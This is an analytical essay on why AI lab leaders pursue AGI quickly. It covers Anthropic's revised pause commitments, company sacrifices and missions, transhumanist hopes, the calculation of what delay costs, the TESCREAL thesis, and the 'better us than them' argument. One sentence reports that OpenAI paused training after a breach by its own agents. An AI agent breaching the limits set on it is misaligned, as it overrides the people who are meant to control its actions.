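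Under the version in force since July, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons or AI. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

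Anthropic has not committed to any delay if it is in a close race with a careless competitor, though it says it would "strongly consider" a pause even then. People worry most about this situation, and many had thought the old policy covered it.

Anthropic added new obligations in return. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals. Williams and Freund welcomed both, although Anthropic chooses the goals and usually judges its own progress toward them. They also argued that if competition prevents a pause, Anthropic should, by its own logic, be pushing harder for regulation.

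The policy did hold where its demands were bearable. Anthropic introduced stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 and has kept them. It says it introduced them alone and at reasonable cost. But it gave up the commitment that might have made it fall behind the frontier, before it had to choose between keeping that commitment and keeping its place. In July it wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers paused while others rushed ahead, had still not arisen. Williams and Freund, whose first reaction was negative, came to think that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping one Anthropic would not have honoured. That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty in 2026, but if the company was never likely to pause, its 2023 promise was poor evidence of how much it would sacrifice for safety.

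### Decisions that had a price

A company's sacrifice is good evidence of conviction only if a company without that conviction would have acted differently. OpenAI's training pause in July 2026 is weak evidence because almost any company would have stopped after a breach by its own agents. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. Altman now calls this fear "a misplaced worry". The fear was probably sincere, but OpenAI sacrificed little by delaying because it was not selling the model.

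Anthropic says it had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and held it back partly to avoid setting off a race. Holding it back may have lost Anthropic the chance to lead a market that OpenAI went on to dominate. But nobody knew then how large that market would be, so the sacrifice probably felt smaller at the time than it looks now.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, which Amodei says cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. This was a noticeable loss, since its sales were then running at about $5 billion a year. But the decision also kept Claude away from potential competitors and pleased people in Washington whose goodwill Anthropic needed.

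Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain by self-interest. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The refusal put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk, and the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Some customers admired the refusal, but Anthropic could not have counted on that. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about how people use their models, but it doesn't show that they would slow down AGI.

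Sutskever also turned down a great deal of money when Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025. He may have hoped that his stake would be worth more later, but a founder who mainly wanted to be rich could have sold.

Other labs have dropped commitments when they became inconvenient. In February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis co-wrote the explanation, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation. In 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its original purpose, xAI gave up that status without announcing the change.

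Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public sets up a harder test of its mission. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly". Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asked whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep that authority after the company missed a revenue target.

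Anthropic's main protection for its mission is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to the filing, directors in the trust's special class will make up a majority of the board. But Ortutay reported that the trust chooses only three of the seven directors by itself. The seventh, who could break a tie, needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. The founders will also hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. So in practice, Anthropic's commitment to its mission will depend heavily on the founders.

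They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Keeping that promise would be strong evidence that they are not mainly after money, but it would not show that they could bear to lose their influence over AGI, as they might in a long pause.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also noted that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A prospectus has to reassure investors, so it may understate what the founders would give up. But investors who buy shares on the basis of the prospectus will have grounds to complain if the company later makes a large sacrifice.

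### What a mission does inside a company

A mission is useful to a company whether or not the company's leaders believe in it. Researchers who can earn millions of dollars a year at any lab have little financial reason to prefer one over another, so a sense of purpose can determine where they go. It also helps keep them there through long hours and public criticism.

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board removed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless it brought him back. According to their letter, the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This was a defensible reading of the charter, in which OpenAI had promised to put humanity first and to help others build AGI if necessary. But most employees did not accept it. They may have believed that the mission needed OpenAI, or Altman in particular.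 Many were also about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which would have been worth far less if the company had collapsed.

A mission also helps to justify raising enormous sums. Altman wrote that OpenAI bought huge amounts of computing power while its revenue was relatively small because of a "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". The Decoder interpreted his principles as also serving to justify OpenAI's business decisions. They may be both sincere and a justification, and as with Pichai's message to his staff, the same words would fit either motive.

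Mission statements are weak evidence of motive because nobody can measure the benefit of humanity as precisely as revenue, and nearly anything that makes a lab richer or more powerful also helps it influence AGI. Kreps told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity", but may not ask how to measure that good.

The law gives a public benefit corporation's mission some force. Directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated purpose and the interests of people it affects, which could protect a board that turned down a profitable deal. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the contrasting example of Twitter, whose directors had little choice but to accept Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they thought he was the wrong owner. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large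 enough holding can sue a company for neglecting its public benefit, even when the intended beneficiary is humanity as a whole.

Employees can also invoke a mission against the leaders who wrote it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, left that spring and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected the refusal to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth, a far larger proportion than any lab has given up for its mission. OpenAI later dropped the requirement and let him keep the equity.

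## Hopes for a transformed human condition

Most of the labs promise in their missions to benefit humanity, but don't describe the benefit there. Their leaders do so in essays and interviews, and critics often call the future they describe transhumanist. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed their biological limits. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the term a wide scope, from longer healthy lives and sharper minds to space colonisation and superintelligent machines.

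The label is too broad to explain why anyone is in a hurry, because it covers at least four hopes: that AI will cure disease and end scarcity, that people will merge with machines, that digital minds will succeed us, and that intelligence will spread into space. Someone can hold one of these hopes and be appalled by another. Musk, for example, runs one company that connects brains to computers and another that builds rockets, yet he says he fell out with a friend over digital successors.

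### Curing disease and ending scarcity

Amodei gave the most detailed account of the medical hope in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. He wrote that, once powerful AI arrived, biology could make 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress in five to ten years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". Doctors would be able to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more and cure most mental illness. People might live to about 150.

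Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene editor CRISPR, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often several each, so he thinks a shortage of talent limits progress more than slow experiments do. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He therefore thinks millions of AI researchers might make such discoveries ten times as fast. He doesn't predict a hundredfold increase, because cells take time to grow and some experiments can't start until others have produced results.

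The CRISPR example benefits from hindsight. Nobody in 1990 knew which bacterial oddity deserved more attention, and a cleverer researcher might have studied a different one. The lifespan forecast is even shakier. Life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, but Amodei concedes that this came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children, and slowing ageing is a different problem. He is less confident about ending poverty than about curing disease, because economies depend on people and institutions that intelligence alone can't fix.

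Hassabis shares the medical hope and has done more than any other lab leader to make it plausible. His work on AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2025 he told the American programme *60 Minutes* that the end of disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". He also expects AGI to bring "radical abundance", partly through new sources of energy. In 2016 Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, set their foundation the goal of curing, preventing or managing all disease, but only by the end of the century.

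Amodei distances himself from the transhumanist tradition. He complains that people who discuss radical AI futures often do so in a "sci-fi" tone, and that some AI company leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He thinks uploading a human mind to a computer is almost certainly possible in principle, but probably not in the period he was writing about. But he looks forward to "biological freedom", in which people control their weight, appearance and reproduction and perhaps live as long as they want. These hopes are transhumanist by Bostrom's definition, so Amodei rejects the tone of transhumanism more than its content.

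*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), an analysis of essays by Altman and Amodei, argues that both men present AGI as history's natural destination, which makes opposing it seem like resisting moral progress. Amodei did write that AI could speed up a journey to where humanity "was already headed". But he was referring to democracy and equal rights, and he says elsewhere in his essay that reaching them will take a great deal of struggle.

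In September 2026, Amodei gave more personal reasons for caring about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that his father had died of a disease that researchers cured just a few years later, and that he himself had survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years earlier (Amodei, 2026). "I feel the urgency personally," he wrote. He now thought AI could cure most major diseases in the *next* five to ten years, whereas in 2024 he had counted five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI.

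His father's death would explain why a delay of only a few years matters so much to him. The head of an AI company also has good commercial reasons to tell such a story. But he told it at the start of an essay calling for slower progress, where it made his conclusion harder to accept. That makes the motive more believable.

### Merging with machines

Altman set out the second hope, that people would merge with AI, in *The Merge*, a short 2017 essay that reads mainly as a plan for survival. He expected superhuman AI to arrive unless people destroyed themselves first, and he thought two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict. People could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or they could find a way to merge with it. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) He called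 a merge "probably our best-case scenario".

Altman seems to have meant it. In 2018 *MIT Technology Review* reported that he had joined the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve people's brains for later uploading. In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a company he co-founded to connect brains with computers.

Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016 for similar reasons, and has described its long-term aim as "symbiosis" with AI. So far its implants have let people with paralysis control computers by thought, which is valuable but far from letting people keep up with a superintelligence.

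Both men therefore treat merging mainly as a way to cope with superintelligence, which gives them little reason to build it sooner and may even be a reason to wait. If people will need implants to compete with superintelligent machines, they should want the implants first, and AI is currently far ahead of implants. Unless only advanced AI can design good enough implants, someone who believes in merging should want to speed up Neuralink and slow down xAI.

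### Digital successors and expansion into space

In April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified about his quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, Page replied that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) called this an "oft-told story". Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because of the insult.

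Musk had an interest in telling it that way, since his case depended on his having started OpenAI for humanity's sake. Page has said almost nothing publicly about the exchange. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue at a party, gave a milder version in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In it, Page did use the word "speciesist" and saw digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. But he expected things to go well if people let digital minds be free, and Tegmark doesn't report him welcoming human extinction. One of Page's main worries was that fear of AI would delay the future he hoped for.

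Philosophy may not have been the only cause of the rift between Musk and Page. Musk also testified that Page never spoke to him again after Musk recruited Sutskever, then a leading Google researcher, to OpenAI.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, openly defends the successor view. In 2023 he said that people should prepare for, but not fear, "the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". He argues that nobody can decide for the whole world, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will end up with the most power. If he is right, succession is likely, but his argument doesn't show that it would be good, which depends on a separate judgement about the value of AI minds.

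Many transhumanists would reject it. Bostrom thought it would be plainly wrong to painlessly kill everyone alive and replace them with six billion similar people, because "human beings are not disposable".

Musk's position has become harder to pin down. In 2014 he tweeted that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, a remark that Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* took as its starting point. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported this as a recasting of his old warning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, concluded that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines", in a reply quoted by Torres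 (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*

But a single sentence about the stars doesn't rule out people going too. Musk again took the human side in an interview released on 1 December. A Chinese digest of the interview, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), reports that he expected total machine intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, and hoped that it would protect people. The interview is better evidence of his view than the post because he explained himself at length.

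In the same interview he gave his reasons for going into space. As a boy he had an existential crisis. Reading Schopenhauer and Nietzsche made it worse, but he then found a way out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. He took from it that people don't yet know which questions to ask about the universe, and that a larger and more widespread consciousness might know. He also wants to keep copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space in case civilisation on Earth fails.

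Other leaders mention space more briefly. Hassabis told *Wired* in 2025 that, if all went well with AGI, people would "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", starting around 2030. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman imagined space colonisation beginning a year after AI solved high-energy physics. This does not seem urgent, since people could still colonise the galaxy if they started twenty years later.

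### The cost of delay

Curing disease gives a much clearer reason to hurry, because people die waiting for cures. A technology's cost of delay is the lives and benefits lost for each year it arrives later. Bostrom used the idea in *Transhumanist Values*, pointing out that 150,000 people were dying every day without access to the enhancements he hoped for. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, made the point more aggressively in 2023. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes his claim that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that the preventable deaths are "a form of murder".

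Andreessen's argument leaves out the chance that AI itself kills people. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. Suppose that AGI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, but might instead cause a catastrophe that killed everyone. Waiting a year then costs 60 million lives. If a year of extra safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, it saves 1% of 8.2 billion, or 82 million lives on average, and the wait is worth it. The costs and benefits are equal when the reduction in risk is

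60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0073,

or about 0.7 percentage points.

This calculation counts only people now alive and gives a death at 90 the same weight as a death at 9. It also assumes that the delay does no harm of its own, for instance by letting a less careful developer catch up.

The assumption that AI would prevent every death is very generous. If it prevented half of them, the threshold would fall to about 0.37 points, and if it prevented a tenth, to 0.07. Whether the cures come all at once or gradually matters less, because a year's delay pushes the whole schedule back by a year. But how much longer people live makes a large difference. Suppose AI gave each of those 60 million people ten more years, while a catastrophe took an average of 40 years from everyone on Earth. Measured in years of life, a year's delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 points.

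These numbers help explain how Amodei can feel the urgency and still want to slow down. He thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Even if AI would prevent every death, a two-year delay would lead to only about as many deaths as would be expected from a 1.5-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction. In 2025 he put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. He didn't mean only extinction, but if extinction made up a quarter of that figure, two years of safety work would have to remove only about a quarter of the extinction risk to be worth the wait.

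Counting future generations changes the answer far more. In "Astronomical Waste", also from 2003, Bostrom estimated how many people the reachable universe could support, and found that each second of delay in colonising it forfeits an enormous number of potential lives. He still put safety ahead of speed. The universe will remain habitable for billions of years, so a delay loses a tiny fraction of those lives, while extinction loses all of them. He concluded that cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects) by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a one-year delay is worth it if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

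Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returned to the subject but considered only people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which works out at about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

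(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

This result comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk under the same formula would be 33%. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, seem to want it built eventually.

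In Bostrom's more realistic model, safety improves over time, and he uses it to find the best time to launch. When the initial risk is low, it is usually best to launch at once. When the risk is higher, it is better to wait, but typically for less than ten years. The best wait is longest when safety research is fairly slow. If the research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, there is little point in waiting unless the risk is so high that nobody should launch at all. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the wait, and expecting life after AGI to be much better shortens it. In many cases, Bostrom would move quickly until AGI is possible and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

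The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It gives everyone the same constant risk of dying each year. For people to have an average of 40 years left, that risk must be 2.5%, more than three times the share of the world's population that dies in a year. Old people bear most of the real risk, so fewer people would die during a short pause than a constant rate implies.

Lab leaders have noticed the paper. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summed up its message as "so we should go for it". The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström called the position "abhorrent" under present circumstances, and accused Amodei of arguing for it too in another paper. At 58, Häggström has more to gain from faster medicine than most people, but he considers AI a serious threat to his chances of reaching 65. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to an online forum, he had warned that anyone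 looking for the best timeline overall would have to weigh other important factors.

How much risk a person would accept to get AGI sooner also depends on their other hopes. Someone who sees digital minds as worthy successors would not consider a world of flourishing AIs without humans a total loss, and so could accept far more risk. Someone whose main hope is for human descendants to fill the galaxy should be the most willing to wait.

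### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres think these hopes come from a family of seven ideologies, which they named TESCREAL after the initials. In a 2024 paper, they argued that this family drives the pursuit of AGI. Besides transhumanism, it includes extropianism and cosmism, two movements that want to settle space and create new kinds of mind, and singularitarianism, the expectation that superhuman AI will arrive fairly soon. The others are rationalism (a community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning), effective altruism (the use of evidence to do as much good as possible) and longtermism (giving great weight to the distant future). Torres writes in *TESCREAL* that followers expect superintelligence to create a utopia of "posthumans" spread across the universe, and therefore want AGI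 as quickly as possible, provided its makers can control it.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the evidence. Gebru and Torres studied the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. They trace transhumanism to 20th-century eugenicists and find a similar preoccupation with intelligence and IQ in today's communities. They name Altman, Musk, Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel among the rich and powerful people who share these ideologies or their vision of the future. They also argue that developers should build systems for well-defined purposes because nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, an argument that doesn't depend on what the builders of AGI believe.

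There is good evidence that these communities helped to start the labs. DeepMind's founders approached Thiel through a 2010 conference on the singularity that Yudkowsky's institute organised, and he became an early investor. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Anthropic's early investors included Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, who all had close ties to effective altruism. Musk called William MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy".

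The connection with eugenics is harder to assess. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist, but people can use the word without sharing his views on eugenics. Amodei comes closest to the subject when he predicts that better embryo screening will prevent most genetic disease and perhaps much mental illness, though he expects screening for complex traits to be controversial. Critics can reasonably worry about which traits parents would choose, but leaving the choice to parents is very different from the forced sterilisation that earlier eugenicists promoted.

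In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the label captures assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share, such as that human minds aren't unique and that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else. But people who share these assumptions can still disagree about what to do. Gebru and Torres put both Yudkowsky and Andreessen in the TESCREAL family, yet Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Brennan compares this to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections but want different governments.

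This is a serious problem for the claim that the ideologies drive the race, because ideas that can also lead someone to demand a ban can't by themselves explain why anyone is speeding up. The label also has a political use. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes how some AI ethics researchers use it to question the legitimacy of work on AI alignment. Much of that work aims to prevent the catastrophe that Yudkowsky fears.

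Torres has since defined the term more broadly, calling it "just a name for the dominant, orthodox Silicon Valley worldview" in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026). Torres argues that most believers reject handing the world to separate AI successors, but hope to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres thinks either route would end the human species as it now exists. Thiel is a good example of those who hope to become posthuman. Torres (2025) recounts in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that when the *New York Times* asked Thiel whether the human race should endure, he hesitated for a long time before saying yes. He then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

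But if TESCREAL means whatever most of Silicon Valley believes, it no longer explains much. People with few ties to these communities also pursue AGI. Zuckerberg spent more than a decade building a social network before he turned to superintelligence, and Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has made AGI his company's goal. The ideologies probably help explain who started trying to build AGI in 2010 and 2015, when there was little money in it, but they explain much less about why so many companies have joined since ChatGPT showed how much money there was to make.

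## The argument that a careful developer should build AGI before a careless one

OpenAI's founders started the lab in 2015 partly because they expected Google to build AGI and wanted someone else to build it first. On 25 May that year, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", so he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a non-profit. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. Both messages appear in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

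This is the simplest form of the "better us than them" argument. People in the industry have used it ever since, but whom they mean by "them" has changed several times.

### Who "they" are

Altman didn't explain in that email what was wrong with Google. A month later he proposed that the new lab should "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", because a future in which many people had AI seemed the safest. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its winning would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". These messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on an online forum. That was Musk's own description of DeepMind's philosophy, and it fits badly with Hassabis's proposal for an international research centre. But the description suggests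 that the founders worried at least as much about one company holding too much power as about an accident.

At the 2026 trial, Musk emphasised safety instead. He testified that Larry Page's lack of concern about human extinction led him to ask what the opposite of Google would be. His answer was "an open-source nonprofit", according to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*.

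By 2017 the founders had also begun to fear one another. OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power, and Musk wanted to run a new for-profit version of it and own most of the shares. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him and Altman that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, and therefore objected to giving Musk "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They didn't fully trust Altman either, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Nine minutes later Musk called the email the final straw and broke off the talks.

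OpenAI (2024) published this thread while Musk was suing the company, so the selection of emails probably favours OpenAI. But it included an email in which Musk said that his initial control would "change quickly". He expected to end up with a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen, the least he would be comfortable with.

For Anthropic's founders, the "them" in "better us than them" was OpenAI. Amodei says he left at the end of 2020 because he no longer trusted its leaders' sincerity, not because of a technical disagreement. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer* reports that he had led the work on the language model GPT-3, but that others made the main decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. The Greek newspaper To Vima adds that the founders left after struggles over power and credit.

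Musk came to see OpenAI as a danger too. In January 2018, three weeks before he said goodbye to OpenAI's staff, he warned that everyone except Google was about to become irrelevant. Five years later, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and was ahead of Google. In March 2023, Musk founded xAI and signed an open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months. In April he said he was starting late but would try to create a third option besides Google and OpenAI, which he accused of training its AI to lie.

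At the trial, Musk argued that the people building AGI should not need to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, Axios reported. In May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose.

OpenAI's founders were discussing China in their emails by July 2017, when Musk forwarded a news article about its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, adding that this might be another reason for OpenAI to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from non-profit to for-profit to government project. Amodei made a related argument in September 2026, when he wrote that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the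 hands of authoritarian powers". This version of the argument is about states, and its strength depends on what a lead in AI would allow a state to do.

The complaint has varied with the rival. Google was said to be likely to concentrate power, Musk to be too fond of control, OpenAI's leaders to be insincere, and China's government to be authoritarian. "Better" has therefore meant several things, and a lab can be better in one way and worse in another. OpenAI ran into this problem within weeks of its launch, because sharing its research would spread power most widely but was not the policy most likely to prevent a disaster. Somebody whose name is redacted wrote to Musk that giving away AI research could be very dangerous. Sutskever conceded that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness might help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. Musk replied "Yup" to his view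 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal.

### The five premises

Without the names, the argument goes like this:

1. Someone will build AGI whether or not we take part.
2. Who leads affects how things turn out.
3. We would do better than the others who might lead.
4. Our taking part improves the outcome more than it speeds up the race.
5. Nothing else we could do would help more.

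The argument concludes that a careful developer should take part in building AGI, and this conclusion depends on all five premises. Altman's email stated two of them, that AGI is inevitable and that it would be better for anyone but Google to build it, and left the reader to supply the rest.

If nobody else would build AGI, a company could avoid the danger by not building it. If AGI would be safe, or catastrophic, no matter who built it, the leading developer's care makes no difference. If the company is no more careful than its competitors, it has only added another competitor. A company that really is more careful can still do harm overall by making its competitors hurry. And even if it does some good, its founders might have done more as regulators, critics or independent safety researchers. In June 2015 Altman was also planning an open letter about regulation, but suggested releasing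 it only after the lab was under way.

How much care matters depends partly on how hard AI safety is. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three possibilities. Existing methods might already be nearly good enough, catastrophe might be avoidable with a great deal of work, or safety might be essentially impossible. The case for a careful developer is strongest in the second, because even a fairly careless company will probably succeed if safety is easy, and a careful one will fail if it is impossible. Anthropic accepts that if safety is impossible, nobody should develop very advanced AI and its own job would be to raise the alarm. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

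Some invented numbers show how the premises interact. Suppose that a careless developer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 10% chance. Without the careful company, a careless one is certain to build AGI. If the careful company joins, it has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, so the overall risk becomes

(1/3 × 10%) + (2/3 × 20%) ≈ 16.7%.

Joining reduces the risk by 3.3 percentage points. If the extra competition makes everyone less careful and adds more risk than that, the company has made things worse. If its founders have overrated themselves, and their true risk is 18% rather than 10%, joining reduces the risk by only 0.7 points, and even a little extra haste would cancel that benefit.

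The argument also depends heavily on whether AGI is inevitable. If there is some chance that nobody will build AGI unless the careful company does, the risk of staying out is less than 20%. Even if joining doesn't make anyone hurry, it makes the world safer only if the chance that someone else would build AGI is above about 83% (16.7 ÷ 20). This calculation leaves out the benefits of AGI. A founder who expects it to cure most diseases could reasonably accept a lower figure, but would then be relying on those benefits rather than on the claim that joining makes the world safer.

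### Being first, being near the front, or just taking part

"Taking part" can mean at least three things, and they need different amounts of support.

The most ambitious aim for a careful developer is to build AGI first. Altman's proposed mission in 2015 was to create the *first* general AI. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed the best results every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage", which would give it a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI was created. Trying to be first makes sense if the winner will control what happens next, but there is much less reason to rush if the company in second place will have nearly as much influence.

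Anthropic's founding argument was that it should be near the frontier of AI development. In *Core views*, it argued that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Safety researchers therefore need frontier models to study. But they don't need the best model in the world, and they may not need to build the model themselves. During their eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR's staff examined results for unreleased models without training a frontier model of their own. Outsiders can do this only if a lab gives them access, which is a good argument for requiring labs to do so but a weaker one for founding another lab.

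A commenter on a forum copy of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to be near the front but not at the front, to avoid speeding up the race. That limit would be sensible if a company could keep to it, but Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* why this is difficult. He uses "race to the top" to mean competition in which one company's safety practices push others to match them, not "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He thinks this works to some extent from behind but better for the leading company, and he acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The reason for being near the front is therefore also a reason for moving ahead, and the argument doesn't specify a point at which a company should stop. Whether the benefits have outweighed the acceleration is an empirical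 question.

The least ambitious version of the argument supports only working in the field at all. Amodei writes that whether to do so was the "basic, haunting question" he faced before Anthropic existed, and in 2016 he helped to study the risks of AI while working at someone else's lab. To justify that choice, a person need only think that AI will be a little safer with them in the field, not that the winner takes control or that their employer should win. This weaker claim is much easier to believe, but it can't justify spending billions of dollars to overtake a competitor.

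### Would someone else build it anyway?

Amodei gave the fullest defence of the view that powerful AI is inevitable in January 2026. He expected others to build it nearly as fast if one company stopped, and he argued that it almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and raw computation.

He is almost certainly right about a single company today. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would still have the money, the chips and most of the knowledge, and many of Anthropic's researchers would probably join them.

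No company or individual could stop AGI from being built by acting alone, but the companies may be able to stop it together. Only a few firms can afford to train frontier models, and they depend on even fewer suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. A small group of governments could make AGI much harder to build if they agreed to. On this view, a fairly small number of people are choosing to build AGI.

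Amodei's own proposals support this objection. In the same essay he called for slowing authoritarian countries by denying them chips, and wrote that export controls "appear to mostly just work". If so, governments can withhold the raw computation from which he says AI emerges. He could reply that controls would delay those countries by only a few years, and that American politicians have resisted even mild ones because there is so much money to be made. That is a serious reply, but it makes the claim of inevitability a forecast about politics, and whether such a forecast comes true depends partly on what influential people, including Amodei, say.

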